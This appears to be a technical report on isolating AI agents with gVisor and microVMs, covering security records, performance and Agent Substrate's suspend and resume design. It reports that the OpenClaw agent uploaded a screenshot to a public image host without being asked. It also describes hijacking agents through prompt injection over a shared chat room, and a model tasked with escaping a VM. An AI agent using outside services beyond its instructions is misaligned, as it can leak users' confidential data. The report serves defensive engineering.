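Some attacks don't use system calls. In a side-channel attack, a program works out another program's secrets from the processor's behavior, such as small differences in timing. A sandboxed program runs its ordinary instructions directly on the processor, and gVisor steps in only for system calls and memory faults. So operators have to protect themselves by updating the host's kernel and the processor's firmware. Virtual machines have the same problem. gVisor's security record lists one such flaw, Retbleed, which needed a fix outside gVisor and which a virtual machine would not have prevented.

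Devices also weaken the argument. gVisor keeps programs away from most specialised hardware, but it makes exceptions for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. To let a program use a GPU, gVisor relays its requests to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel, and the Sentry's seccomp rules have to allow this. The program can then reach a large body of code that gVisor has not reimplemented, so the premise that the Sentry handles every request itself is not quite true. gVisor has had two security flaws in GPU environments, both since fixed, that a virtual machine would have stopped.

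An operator can also lose the protection by mistake. A flaw or a wrong setting in the software that launches containers could start one without gVisor, and the agent's work would look the same. The operator can check by running dmesg inside the container, which prints the kernel's log. In gVisor, that log begins with "Starting gVisor..." and continues with invented messages such as "Digging up root...". This confirms that the Sentry is handling the program's requests, but not that the operator shared the right folders. For example, "runsc do", a convenience command for trying out gVisor, lets the sandboxed program read the host's entire file system by default.

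gVisor leaves limits on memory and processor time to the host. An operator can cap a whole sandbox, but the Sentry does not enforce limits between the programs inside it, so one runaway process can starve the others.

gVisor does not control how a program uses the access it has been given. According to the project's README, users should be careful about what data they make available to a container, because gVisor doesn't limit that access. If an operator gives an agent a customer database and an open network connection, the agent can copy the database to a stranger's server without attacking either kernel.

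### Three agents on one machine

In April, Perot and Chen (2026) combined these parts in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*. They rented a virtual machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs and installed three agent programs on it, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent. Each agent had its own sandbox and used a different language model. The models ran on the same machine in a fourth sandbox, under a program called Ollama, and a chat server in a fifth let the agents talk to their user and to one another. Perot and Chen admit that the setup makes little practical sense, but it is a useful example because they published every setting.

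GPU access is the best-handled part of the setup, because only Ollama's container received the GPUs. The agents sent their prompts to Ollama over the network, so a hijacked agent would have had to take over Ollama before it could directly access NVIDIA's driver.

Other settings were looser than they needed to be. The command that installed gVisor turned on GPU support, raw network packets and a type of socket shared with the host for every container that used the standard configuration. The chat server, for example, had no obvious use for any of these. Perot and Chen later created a second configuration for a container with special network needs. An operator who copied their work could create a separate configuration for each such exception and keep the standard one strict.

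Hermes Agent had the most elaborate protection. Its web browser ran in one sandbox and its web-crawling tools in several others. It sent code to yet another sandbox, which had a copy of Docker running inside gVisor. Code that ran there could not directly read the agent's own files, but all of Hermes's commands went to that one sandbox and shared a Sentry. Perot and Chen would have liked a separate gVisor sandbox for each tool call, but they found gVisor too hard to build into existing programs, which they call a current drawback.

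They also worried that Camofox, the browser they had chosen for Hermes, might be malicious. They built it in a temporary sandbox to keep the build scripts away from the host, then copied the finished package to the host and ran it in a new sandbox. Only the copying exposed the host, because Docker on the host had to unpack a file that untrusted code had produced.

Despite the sandboxes, the agents could influence one another because all three could read the same chat room. An attacker who hijacked one through prompt injection could have used it to post instructions for the others, over connections the operators had deliberately allowed.

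OpenClaw demonstrated the same limit when Perot and Chen asked it for a screenshot of gVisor's website. Its interface could not display the image, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting service and replied with a link, although nobody had told it to use an outside service. This did no harm because the website was public. If the screenshot had shown a confidential document, the upload would have leaked it, and every packet would still have passed through Netstack normally.

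Perot and Chen conclude that gVisor is "necessary, but not sufficient" for autonomous agents. It isn't necessary, because microVMs can also keep an agent away from the host's kernel, but they are right that it isn't sufficient. They recommend keeping passwords, access keys and the software that enforces an agent's permissions outside the agent's main sandbox, where the agent cannot change or steal them. Their own example doesn't follow this advice, because PicoClaw's GitHub access key was in a settings file inside its sandbox, where any code that hijacked the agent could have read it.

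## gVisor's security record, its cost in speed and the microVM alternative

Perot and Chen write that gVisor provides "empirically-equivalent security" to a virtual machine, although auditors often trust only the virtual machine. Their evidence is gVisor's own security record, a public list of flaws, mostly in Linux, that records whether gVisor stopped each one.

### What the security record counts

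In August 2026 the record covered 109 high-impact flaws. gVisor's developers chose them mainly from Google's security bulletins for its managed Kubernetes service, and say the list is not comprehensive. They mark 105 of the flaws (96%) as "defended".

| Year | Flaws listed | Defended by gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 and 2020 | 3 | 3 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 17 | 16 |
| 2023 | 13 | 13 |
| 2024 | 20 | 19 |
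| 2025 | 28 | 28 |
| 2026, to August | 25 | 24 |

Most of these flaws are in the Linux kernel, such as in its code for filtering network traffic or queuing packets. The Sentry answers system calls with different code, so programs in gVisor usually don't reach the flawed code. One such flaw, Copy Fail, lets a user with few rights take full control of a Linux machine. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned in May that the flaw affected Kubernetes and several clouds, and that a working exploit was already circulating. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code and concluded that flaws like this one apply directly to ordinary containers but largely not to gVisor.

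Of the four flaws that gVisor did not stop, a virtual machine would have stopped the two GPU flaws. It would not have stopped Retbleed or a flaw in how gVisor and ordinary container software both prepared a container's files. gVisor's developers don't say whether a virtual machine would have stopped the other 105, so the record doesn't contain the comparison that Perot and Chen cite it for.

Most of the 105 let a program take over the kernel beneath its container. In a virtual machine, that would be the virtual machine's own kernel, so the attacker would still be confined. The clear exception is Januscape, a 2026 flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, which lets a virtual machine take over its host. If a virtual machine would have contained the other 104, a rough estimate of its total is 106 of 109, against 105 for gVisor, so "equivalent" is a fair description on this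 list.

But the list favors both gVisor and virtual machines, because it consists mainly of attacks on a kernel that neither lets the program touch directly. It leaves out most flaws in gVisor itself and in the software that runs virtual machines, which are the ones an attacker would need. An exploit written for Linux may also fail in gVisor simply because its author expected Linux, whereas an attacker who knew that a service used gVisor would study the Sentry instead.

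### gVisor's own flaws

Researchers identify published security flaws by their CVE numbers in a shared public catalogue. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that collects these entries, lists nine for gVisor: three from 2018, none from 2019 to 2023, and six since. The first let a sandboxed program rename files on the host, according to *CVE-2018-16359 Detail*, an entry by the US standards agency NIST. Four milder flaws, published in 2024 and 2025, exposed some network details, let an attacker crash a sandbox, or gave users access to restricted files.

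The two flaws from autumn 2026 are more serious. The first, a flaw in the Gofer rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, became public on 25 September, three days after the CNCF reviewed gVisor's application and three days before it accepted the project. If the host had a certain Linux feature for creating devices turned on, an attacker who could supply the container's image, the package of software it starts from, could run code on the host with full rights. The attack went through the Gofer, so the attacker did not need a second flaw to break the Sentry first. Some agent services let customers supply their own images, so an attacker could do the same by signing up.

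The second flaw, published on 9 October with a severity of 8.5, let a sandboxed program run its own code inside the Sentry. The Sentry's limited rights on the host still confined the attacker, as gVisor's two-barrier design intended. The cause was a memory error, which the Go language usually prevents, involving the store from which the Sentry hands out memory to programs. gVisor's developers apparently have to manage that store themselves.

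gVisor had already fixed the October flaw in its release of 31 August, more than five weeks before publication. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the same order in four earlier cases, where the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the flaw was public knowledge. Operators who always ran the latest version had protection early. Those who update only after a security warning had none for months, while anyone could read the fix in gVisor's source code and work out what it repaired.

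gVisor's rules also keep its count low. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw generally gets a CVE number only if it crosses the sandbox's boundary, is specific to gVisor, and does not require an attacker who already controls the sandbox's settings. Linux developers assign numbers far more freely. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count about 3,500 for the kernel in two years, so the contrast with gVisor's nine reflects reporting habits and the size of the code as well as its quality.

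### The same count for microVMs

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study allows a closer comparison. They covered the two years to May 2026 and ran all five products on one physical server. The table gives their results for gVisor, two microVM programs and runc, the tool that usually starts ordinary containers.

| | CVEs in two years | Possible escapes to the host | Host system calls allowed | Automated bug search by the project |
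|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 84 | Continuous, with public results |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | 55 | None in its public code |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | Filtered, number unknown | Test code exists but does not run continuously |
| runc | 4 | 4 | No filter | Limited, through an outside service |

The measured figure of 84 host calls is higher than the 68 given by the personal blog. At 84, the Sentry can use about a quarter of the calls in gVisor's x86-64 table. Firecracker uses 55, so the argument that gVisor exposes little of the host's kernel applies at least as well to Firecracker, though a microVM also depends on KVM, which is kernel code.

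A low count of published flaws can mean that a program is sound or that few people have examined it. The fifth product uses libkrun, a microVM library with no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank it because they found no sign that anyone had searched it systematically. gVisor compares well in how thoroughly it has been examined, although Amazon may test Firecracker privately. The study covers only an organisation running untrusted code on its own machines, and excludes attacks by one customer on another, which are a cloud provider's main worry.

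More flaws emerged in both virtual machines and gVisor in the months after the study. In July, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported on Januscape, which Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* describes as the first escape from a virtual machine that works on both AMD and Intel processors. By August, two serious flaws had been found in Kata Containers. *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes one that gave an attacker full rights on the host in a particular configuration. The other, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026), let an attacker read or change any file on the host. Kata's developers fixed both in version 3.31.0. gVisor's Gofer flaw followed in September, and the PwnEscape bug, which exposed host memory at Vercel, followed in October.

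In 2026, gVisor, Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and Kata each had at least one flaw that might have let an attacker reach the host. The numbers are too small to rank them. They are consistent with Perot and Chen's claim of equivalence, but also with a considerable difference in either direction, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

Critics of gVisor object more to its design than to its security record. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* argues that the host's kernel is still shared, that the Sentry's calls still reach it, and that a software boundary is weaker than a hardware one. Edera sells a competing product, but the academic paper *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) also ranks gVisor's isolation below Kata's, because the host handles some system calls. The argument has some force, since an attacker who controls the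 Sentry can make 84 kinds of request to the host's kernel with no hardware in between. But a microVM's boundary is also partly software. KVM and the program that runs the microVM must both be correct, and the flaws of 2026 were in that code.

For an operator, updates may matter more than this choice, because a well-designed boundary is little help if its software is out of date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted edition of E2B, a sandbox product for agents, had kept the same default Firecracker version for 399 days. That version still lacked the fix for a serious flaw that might allow an escape, 44 days after Firecracker's developers had released the fix. Another product, arrakis, had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days.

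### AI models as bug hunters

Language models have made such flaws easier to find. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine on a Linux computer. The model worked unaided for hours and escaped three times. It first used published flaws, then other published flaws whose fixes had not reached ordinary updates. After the researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, the model found several flaws that nobody had reported. The software was QEMU, which imitates far more hardware than Firecracker and so gives an attacker more to exploit. Escaping a microVM might have taken longer.

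Models have found flaws in the other layers as well. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. Edera says that Anthropic reported one of the two Firecracker flaws of 2026, which suggests that a model found it too. gVisor had 25 recorded flaws in 2026 by August, compared with 28 in all of 2025, though AI may not be the only cause of the faster pace.

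With so many Linux flaws being found, it is more valuable to keep programs away from the host's kernel. That favours gVisor and microVMs over ordinary containers, but it doesn't clearly favour either of the two over the other, since a model can search the Sentry's public source code as easily as Firecracker's. The Trail of Bits test also makes gVisor's practice of fixing flaws long before announcing them look riskier, because a model that can read a fix and build an attack from it leaves operators less time to update.

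### Why some programs slow down and others don't

gVisor intercepts only system calls and memory faults, so a long calculation takes about as long as it would in a normal container, and reading and writing memory the program already has is no slower. System calls take longer. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes part of the extra time to gVisor's design and the rest to its versions of Linux features, which are less polished than the originals. Developers can reduce the second part by improving those versions.

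The slowdown depends on how much work a program does between system calls. The guide's example is Redis, a database that mostly reads a short request, looks something up and replies. Small operations slow down a lot, and bigger ones less, because more of their time goes into the database's own work. A web server that hands out small files also performs badly, while training a neural network on the processor is barely affected. The guide's charts were measured on an old type of processor and mostly with an older, slower way of catching system calls, so they are still useful for the general pattern but not for exact values.

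Loading software libraries is a hidden file operation. On a server with an AMD Ryzen 5 3600 processor, Andronchik and Lokhmakov started Python a hundred times and loaded two common data libraries each time. The Sentry made about 13,000 host calls per run, compared with about 750 for a program that printed a line of text. These counts don't measure time, but they show how many host calls one short command can cause. Coding agents often run Python and Node.js programs with many imports and build software from source, which Google Cloud likewise names as the work most affected by file overhead.

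gVisor's developers made two large improvements in 2023. Ranjan (2023), in *Rootfs Overlay*, explains that gVisor began to keep its layer of changes to the container's installed software in memory, which avoids many requests to the Gofer. For shared folders, gVisor's *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) reported that directfs more than doubled the speed of a test that repeatedly asked for a file's details. Ant Group's engineers had acknowledged in a post for gVisor (2021) that both academics and companies complained about gVisor's performance. Academic studies from 2019 and 2020 therefore measured a design that has since changed considerably.

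Recent measurements are scarce and cover other tasks. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare AI agents running on Kubernetes, found that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so gVisor added at most about 1% to that wait. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would hardly slow down. One that compiles a large project between requests might slow down noticeably, but the paper did not measure that.

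File benchmarks can also be misleading. In August 2026 a user named Jim Junior wrote in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* that disk operations ran five to six times faster in gVisor than in an ordinary container. gVisor cannot make a disk faster, so his test probably measured data held in memory. An operator would learn more by timing an agent's real tasks, such as installing a project's packages and running its tests, with and without gVisor.

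### The Linux patches that most users lack

Google, Ant Group and Modal run gVisor on modified Linux kernels. Andrei Vagin proposed one such modification to the Linux developers in July 2022. On gVisor's KVM platform, gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, can answer many system calls while the processor stays in virtual machine mode. When the Sentry needs the host, the processor normally has to leave that mode, let a program on the host make the call, and return, which is slow. The proposed change let the Sentry run a host system call directly (Vagin, 2022). According to Vagin, Google and Ant Group already had private code for this, and Google's kernel had a subsystem, similar to KVM, built for gVisor.

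An earlier proposal offered a way to intercept system calls without virtualisation hardware. In a test that only made system calls, Vagin found it more than five times faster than the older Linux method gVisor then used. Real programs would have gained less because they also do other work.

In the 2022 discussion, at least some of the resistance was about the code, whereas Perot and Chen say kernel maintainers refused patches because Google owned gVisor. Vagin himself called the shortcut a "backdoor" for most KVM users and therefore wanted it off by default. Thomas Gleixner, a kernel maintainer who signs as tglx (2022), asked whether Vagin had tried an existing Linux feature and suggested developing a lighter kind of signal. A neutral owner would have faced these technical questions too. This one exchange cannot show why maintainers turned down other patches.

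Without the patches, other users can use Systrap, or KVM on machines that support it. The three companies have not published a comparison of the modified and standard kernels on the same agent tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much speed they are missing. A customer who tries gVisor on Google's cloud may also get better results than on a standard kernel elsewhere.

### Start time, memory and compatibility

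*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured how long each system took to start a container. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68, Kata 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. The paper presents Edera's product, which competes with all of them, so Edera had no reason to favor gVisor. The Firecracker figure is much higher than the "low hundreds of milliseconds" given by *Tracekit Box* (2026), whose developers chose Firecracker for their agent sandboxes because it combined strong isolation with a fast start. The two figures probably measure different things, since starting a bare microVM takes less work than preparing a complete container inside it.

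Operators can hide most of this delay by starting microVMs before they need them, as *Goldilocks Isolation* points out, but idle microVMs take up memory. Operators can also restore a saved sandbox. In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported restoring one with 2 GiB of memory in 939 milliseconds from disk, or 71 milliseconds when the data was already in the host's memory.

gVisor sandboxes return unused memory to the host, so the developers advertise "orders of magnitude more sandboxes per node" in *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. A difference that large would require most sandboxes to be idle, because any system has to supply the memory that programs are using. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, E2B's microVMs had about half a gigabyte of memory each by default, and arrakis's had more than 18 gigabytes. At E2B's default, a server with 64 GiB could guarantee about 135 sandboxes their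 full allocation. It could host more by assuming that they won't all need their memory at once, but a microVM's inner kernel tends to keep memory it has already used.

MicroVMs are compatible with more software than gVisor because they run a real Linux kernel. Tencent ran more than 74,000 comparisons between gVisor and ordinary containers before using gVisor to train agents. About 1.7% of its test cases had compatibility problems, which its engineers say they investigated and resolved. Even a small share matters in training, since the model may be penalised for correct code if the sandbox causes a test to fail. Other companies would have to repeat some of this work because their agents may run different software.

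Tencent's engineers, writing for gVisor (2026), chose it partly because it works inside ordinary virtual machines. Some cloud providers let microVMs do the same through nested virtualisation, in which one virtual machine runs inside another, though this can be slow. The engineers' claim that microVMs must run directly on physical servers is therefore too strong. They also found gVisor easier than microVMs to use with GPUs, though its isolation is weakest there.

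| | gVisor | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Application kernel with limited host calls | Processor hardware, KVM and a small supporting program | Processor hardware, KVM and a supporting program | A microVM around each pod, run by a program the operator chooses |
| Start time in *Goldilocks Isolation* | 0.68 s | 2.4 s | Not tested | 1.9 s |
| Memory | Grows and shrinks with use | Size set for each microVM | Size set for each microVM | Size set for each microVM, plus Kata's own software |
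| Compatibility | Most Linux programs, with gaps | Real Linux kernel, few devices | Real Linux kernel, more devices | Real Linux kernel, works with container tools |
| Needs hardware virtualisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When each makes sense

gVisor suits an operator who rents ordinary virtual machines and wants to fit many mostly idle agents onto them. It also suits agents whose time goes into waiting for a model or into calculation. The operator should install new releases promptly, without waiting for a security notice, and should be careful with images and GPUs supplied by customers.

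A microVM is the better choice when agents need unusual Linux features, compile large projects all day, or work for a customer whose auditors insist on virtualisation. It makes most sense for a company that has physical servers or a cloud with good nested virtualisation. Agent Substrate supports both kinds of isolation, so a company that adopts it still has to choose between them.

An operator who fears a determined attacker can also give each customer a separate virtual machine and run that customer's agents in gVisor inside it. An attacker who escaped from gVisor would then need another flaw to reach any other customer's machine. This costs more because customers can no longer share spare memory, but it doesn't require nested virtualisation.

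## How Agent Substrate suspends and resumes agents

gVisor and microVMs can both keep an agent's code away from the host, but neither tells an operator what to do with thousands of agents that sit idle most of the day. Agent Substrate saves an idle agent to storage, gives its place on the machine to another agent, and restores it when its next request arrives.

### Actors and workers

Agent Substrate separates agents from pods. An actor is one agent session, with its own memory, files and network rules. A worker is a pod that is already running and can host an actor. An actor can run on one worker, be suspended, and later resume on another. While suspended, it uses storage but no processor time or memory on any worker.

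Fajobi (2026) points out in *Making Running Optional* that any packaged program, not just an AI agent, can be an actor if it works in bursts and can survive being saved and restored. It also has to answer web requests, because a request wakes it. Baeke (2026), in *Agents that sleep on your own Kubernetes cluster with Agent Substrate*, met that requirement by putting a small web server in front of an agent that calls Anthropic's Claude.

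An operator describes a kind of actor in a template, which names the program, its size and how much of it to save. Agent Substrate then starts the program and saves the result as a "golden snapshot". Every new actor begins as a copy of this snapshot, so the slow startup happens only once per template. Making the golden snapshot took 60 to 90 seconds in the example in kagent's *Code Share*, a guide to running kagent agents on Agent Substrate.

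A worker can probably host several actors at once. Baeke, who tried version 1.0 in November, writes that a worker accepts actors until its processor time and memory run out. The limit was one in June, and Agent Substrate's website still shows one active actor on each pod, probably because the developers lifted the limit before 1.0 without updating the picture. Each actor has its own sandbox, whether or not it shares a worker.

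An actor is always in one of four states:

| State | What is happening | Does the actor occupy a worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | The actor exists only as a record and a snapshot. New actors start here. | No |
| Resuming | Agent Substrate is restoring the actor | Yes |
| Running | The actor is handling requests | Yes |
| Suspending | Agent Substrate is saving the actor | Yes |

According to kagent's guide, only a running actor holds a worker, but the website's illustration shows one worker busy with a resuming actor and another with a suspending one. Slow saving and restoring therefore reduce the number of actors that a pool of workers can serve.

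### One request from start to finish

Five components do the work, and most of their names begin with "ate":

| Component | Where it runs | Job |
|---|---|---|
| atenet | In the cluster's network | Receives requests and forwards them to the right actor |
| ateapi | In the control plane | Keeps the actors' records, assigns workers, and directs each suspend and resume |
| atecontroller | In the control plane | Asks Kubernetes for the pods that serve as workers |
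| atelet | On every machine with workers | Moves snapshots to and from storage and prepares the program's files |
| ateom | Inside every worker | Tells gVisor or the microVM software to save or restore an actor |

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example returns from lunch and asks the coding agent to correct its diagram. The agent is suspended. Combining the accounts by Fajobi, kagent and Google, the request goes through these steps:

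1. atenet's router reads the actor's name from the request, asks ateapi to make sure that the actor is running, and holds the request in memory.
2. ateapi locks the actor's record so that no other request can start a second copy. It picks a free worker and marks the actor as resuming.
3. atelet, on that worker's machine, fetches the snapshot from storage.
4. ateom has gVisor or the microVM software restore the actor.
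5. ateapi marks the actor as running, and the router sends the request over an encrypted connection to the worker. A listener there checks that the connection comes from the router and passes the request only to the actor currently assigned to that worker.
6. When the agent has finished its turn, ateapi has the actor saved again and returns the worker to the pool.

If the agent is already running, the router skips the restoration and forwards the request immediately.

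The router can hold only a limited number of requests. If every worker is busy, it keeps trying for a while, and it turns new requests away once it reaches its limit. Fajobi says this limit is why a quick restore doesn't guarantee a quick answer, since an agent that takes half a second to wake may still have to wait much longer for a free worker.

An operator's savings depend partly on when Agent Substrate suspends an actor. Google writes that this happens when the actor's turn finishes, and a coding agent may call the model dozens of times in one turn. If the whole agent program runs inside the actor, the actor keeps its worker during those calls, even though it does nothing while the model answers. Google's estimate that agents are idle 90 to 95% of the time includes these waits, so it overstates how long such a worker is free for other actors.

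An operator can recover some of that time by running the agent program elsewhere and using actors only for its tools, as Agent Substrate's website also suggests. Agent Substrate could then suspend the actor while the model answers, but it would have to restore the actor before each tool call and save it afterward. This is worthwhile only if saving and restoring take much less time than the model takes to answer.

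### Why the records are outside Kubernetes

Kubernetes gradually brings a cluster into line with what an operator has declared, which suits decisions that change a few times a day. An actor's record changes four times each cycle, going from suspended to resuming, running, suspending and back to suspended. At 500 cycles a second, that would be 2,000 state changes a second, plus the changes to workers' records. Kubernetes would have to write them all to etcd, the same database that short-lived pods overwhelm.

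The developers therefore gave Kubernetes only the slow decisions. In the versions Fajobi and kagent describe, Kubernetes kept the templates and the settings for each pool of workers. ateapi kept the records of actors and workers in Redis or the closely related Valkey, databases that hold their data in memory for speed. ateapi could find a free worker in its own records without waiting for the Kubernetes scheduler. Fajobi argues that declared settings and constantly changing records need different treatment, not that Valkey is always faster than etcd.

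The separation has disadvantages. The usual Kubernetes command for listing a cluster's contents doesn't show actors, so administrators have to install an extra tool to see them. Kubernetes also provides access rules and a change log only for its own records, so Agent Substrate has to supply equivalents for actors.

Assigning an actor to a worker changes both of their records, but a Redis cluster may store the two in different parts of the database, where one operation can't update both. If ateapi fails halfway, the records may not match. The developers dealt with this by numbering each version of a record and making every step safe to repeat, so that a second attempt can continue from where the first stopped. This was not always enough in the early versions. A demonstration that a developer proposed in June included a repair job for when Agent Substrate had lost track of its free workers.

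Baeke found that by version 1.0 the actor and template records had moved to PostgreSQL, a conventional database, and only the pool settings were still in Kubernetes. PostgreSQL can update both records in a single transaction, which may be one reason for the change. Slow and fast decisions are still handled separately, but templates are now on the fast side.

### What a snapshot contains

The operator chooses how much of an actor to save. According to Baeke, a snapshot can contain only the actor's attached storage volumes, all of its files including those volumes, or all of its files and the memory of its running programs. An actor saved without its memory has to restart its programs. When memory is included, a Python program, for example, resumes at the line it had reached, with its data still loaded.

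Baeke tested this strictly by keeping his agent's conversation only in the program's memory, so the agent could not remember anything after a suspend unless the snapshot contained the running program. Similarly, in the project's simplest demonstration, a small web server counts its requests in memory, and the count continues after a suspend and a resume.

Agent Substrate normally saves snapshots to object storage, a service that holds large files and that any machine in the cluster can reach. It supports Google's service and any other that uses Amazon's S3 interface. Fajobi also describes a lighter operation called a pause, which leaves the snapshot on the machine's own disk. The snapshot then doesn't have to cross the network, but the actor's state is lost if that machine fails.

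#### Saving a gVisor actor

gVisor is well suited to this because of the Sentry. Open files, running processes, timers and network connections are all entries in the Sentry's own memory. To save an actor, ateom runs gVisor's checkpoint command, which writes out the Sentry's state together with the memory of the actor's programs. By default, it leaves out any block of memory that contains only zeros.

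When gVisor restores an actor, it first loads the Sentry's state and lets the actor's programs start, then loads the rest of their memory in the background, according to gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore*. If a program needs a block that hasn't loaded, gVisor fetches that block next. An agent with a large data set in memory can therefore answer a simple question before most of the data has loaded, but a request that needs the whole data set still has to wait for all of it.

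A restored program also has to handle the time it spent suspended. gVisor stops the clock that programs use to measure intervals, so a timer with 30 seconds left still has at least 30 seconds left afterwards. But the time of day jumps forward, so an alarm set for noon goes off immediately if noon has passed. Fajobi warns that connections and credentials may also be out of date. The server at the other end of a connection isn't notified that the agent was suspended, and may have closed the connection hours ago. gVisor provides a file that programs can read to check whether they have just been restored, but developers have to write the code that checks it and reconnects.

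When an actor resumes on a different machine, gVisor checks that the new processor has every feature that was enabled on the old one. Agent Substrate's website says that an actor can resume on "any ready worker", but with gVisor this is true only of workers that pass the check. In a cluster with several generations of processors, an operator can restrict all actors to the features that the machines share, though programs that would have used the newer features then run somewhat slower.

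#### Saving a microVM actor

For microVMs, Agent Substrate uses Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor. The microVM's own Linux kernel holds the record of open files and processes, so the snapshot has to cover all of the virtual machine's memory, including the kernel, and the state of its processor and virtual devices. The kernel resumes with the programs without rebooting, but the snapshot includes memory that a gVisor actor would not have.

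#### The cost of large snapshots

Saving an actor takes longer the more memory it uses. This worried the developers enough that they tested a different design in June. Tim Hockin, a Google engineer on the project, described the experiment to its mailing list in Hockin (2026), *Apologies for the confusion around atelet/ateom topics this week*. Agent Substrate is meant to conserve memory, which is scarce and expensive, but every snapshot uses network and disk capacity, which are also scarce.

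The alternative was swap, a long-established Linux feature that moves memory to disk one small block at a time. Linux tracks which blocks have changed and which a program hasn't used recently, so it can often free enough memory by moving only part of an agent's memory, whereas a snapshot has to save all of it. In the proposed design, one program on each machine would have managed all the actors there, and there would probably have been no separate workers.

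Hockin's team built several test programs and timed both methods. With swap, agents answered 20 to 30% sooner after a wake-up on physical machines, but swap was much worse on nested virtual machines. Hockin expected a crowded machine to need most of an agent's memory back anyway, and a machine that ran out of swap space would have had to load agents back into memory to save them properly. The team kept snapshots. Hockin called the tests imperfect because the team had given itself a week, and he thought swap could return later as a second mode.

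This decision was reasonable because many operators rent virtual machines, where microVMs need nested virtualisation, and a gain of 20 to 30% on physical machines would hardly have justified managing many actors in one program. But the experiment did not solve the original problem, and moving an agent with several gigabytes in memory still takes a lot of resources.

### The published performance figures

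| Figure | Where it appears | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes in under 500 ms | Agent Substrate's website and Google's announcement | Any ready worker; no memory size or type of storage |
| More than 500 activations a second | Agent Substrate's website | None |
| Ten times the density of standard container software | Agent Substrate's website | None |
| About 250 actors on 8 pods | The project's README and website | A demonstration with small counting programs |
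| Resumes in about 5 seconds, suspends in 1.2 seconds | A demonstration script proposed in June | Three small actors on two pods, with snapshots in Google's cloud storage |

The 500 ms figure also comes without a percentile, so readers can't tell whether it describes a typical resume or nearly all of them. Royal and Hockin gave a percentile for Agent Sandbox in May, writing that 90% of requests for a new sandbox took no more than 200 ms. It is also unclear when Agent Substrate's measurement ends. gVisor can start a program before its memory has fully loaded, so "resumed" may mean that the program has started or that it has answered a request.

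Resume time depends heavily on the conditions. A developer proposed the June script to Agent Substrate as narration for a video in which three agents share two pods. In it, an agent takes about five seconds to resume, at least ten times as long as the figure Google published in November. Each agent was only a small web server that counted its tasks, and the accompanying guide explained how to add a language model later.

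The two figures are compatible. According to the script, the delay comes from fetching the snapshot from cloud storage, and a copy on a local disk would bring it below a second. Google's November post mentions "tiered storage", which suggests that Agent Substrate now keeps some snapshots closer to the workers. If so, the 500 ms probably applies to an agent that was suspended recently. An agent unused for a week may take longer, because an operator has little reason to keep its snapshot on a fast local disk. Resume time also depends on the agent's size. gVisor's developers restored a 2 GiB sandbox from disk in 939 ms, so an agent that large could meet the target only if its snapshot was already in memory or it could start work before loading had finished.

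The demonstration with eight pods can't have produced the rate of 500 activations a second. If a resume takes half a second, one worker can complete at most two a second, so 500 a second would require 250 workers even if the actors did no work. The developers must have used a much larger pool or much faster resumes, but they don't say which. They also don't say whether a suspend and a resume count as one activation or two.

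The demonstration has 250 actors for 8 pods, or about 31 per pod, which the README calls "30x+ oversubscription". This ratio counts all existing sessions, most of which are suspended. In the illustration on the website, six actors are running, one is resuming and one is suspending, so all eight workers are busy. The other 242 actors are in storage. The operator could create 8,000 idle actors and advertise 1,000 per pod without making the system more efficient. The demonstration does prove that Agent Substrate can keep many sessions separate and restore each one with its memory intact.

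The Stack's *With Agent Substrate, Google chases a Kubernetes moment for AI agents* credits Agent Substrate and a companion project with "97% better hardware efficiency". This figure probably comes from the same demonstration, which ran 250 actors on eight pods, 96.8% fewer than a system with one pod per actor would use. The article quotes the wording of the first release, whose README included the demonstration. If the figure does come from there, it is a reduction in pods for one small test program. An operator should not expect to cut a hardware bill by 97%.

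Nobody outside the project appears to have published measurements of these figures. Baeke used the software himself but takes the 500 ms from its documentation. Fajobi studied the code and the demonstrations, and cautions that the ratio of 250 to 8 doesn't guarantee capacity. kagent's guide comes from developers who work closely with the project. *Agent Substrate Can Power Agents on Kubernetes with kagent*, from Solo.io, the company behind much of kagent, gives resume times of 200 ms for a Firecracker microVM and 50 ms with a lighter kind of isolation. Those times suggest that half a second is achievable, but they are for a system that Solo.io built before it joined Agent Substrate.

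Outsiders can measure resume times themselves. In August, the project's documentation included a guide to load tests and a test program, "glutton", that uses up memory and disk space on demand. A useful test would report resume times at several memory sizes, both for snapshots on a local disk and for snapshots in cloud storage.

The developers' long-term targets, listed by Fajobi, are higher still: one billion actors in a cluster, 1,000 wake-ups a second, and 95% of activations within 100 ms. In the published figures for version 1.0, the wake-up rate is about half the target and the delay is up to five times the target.

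### How many workers 250 agents need

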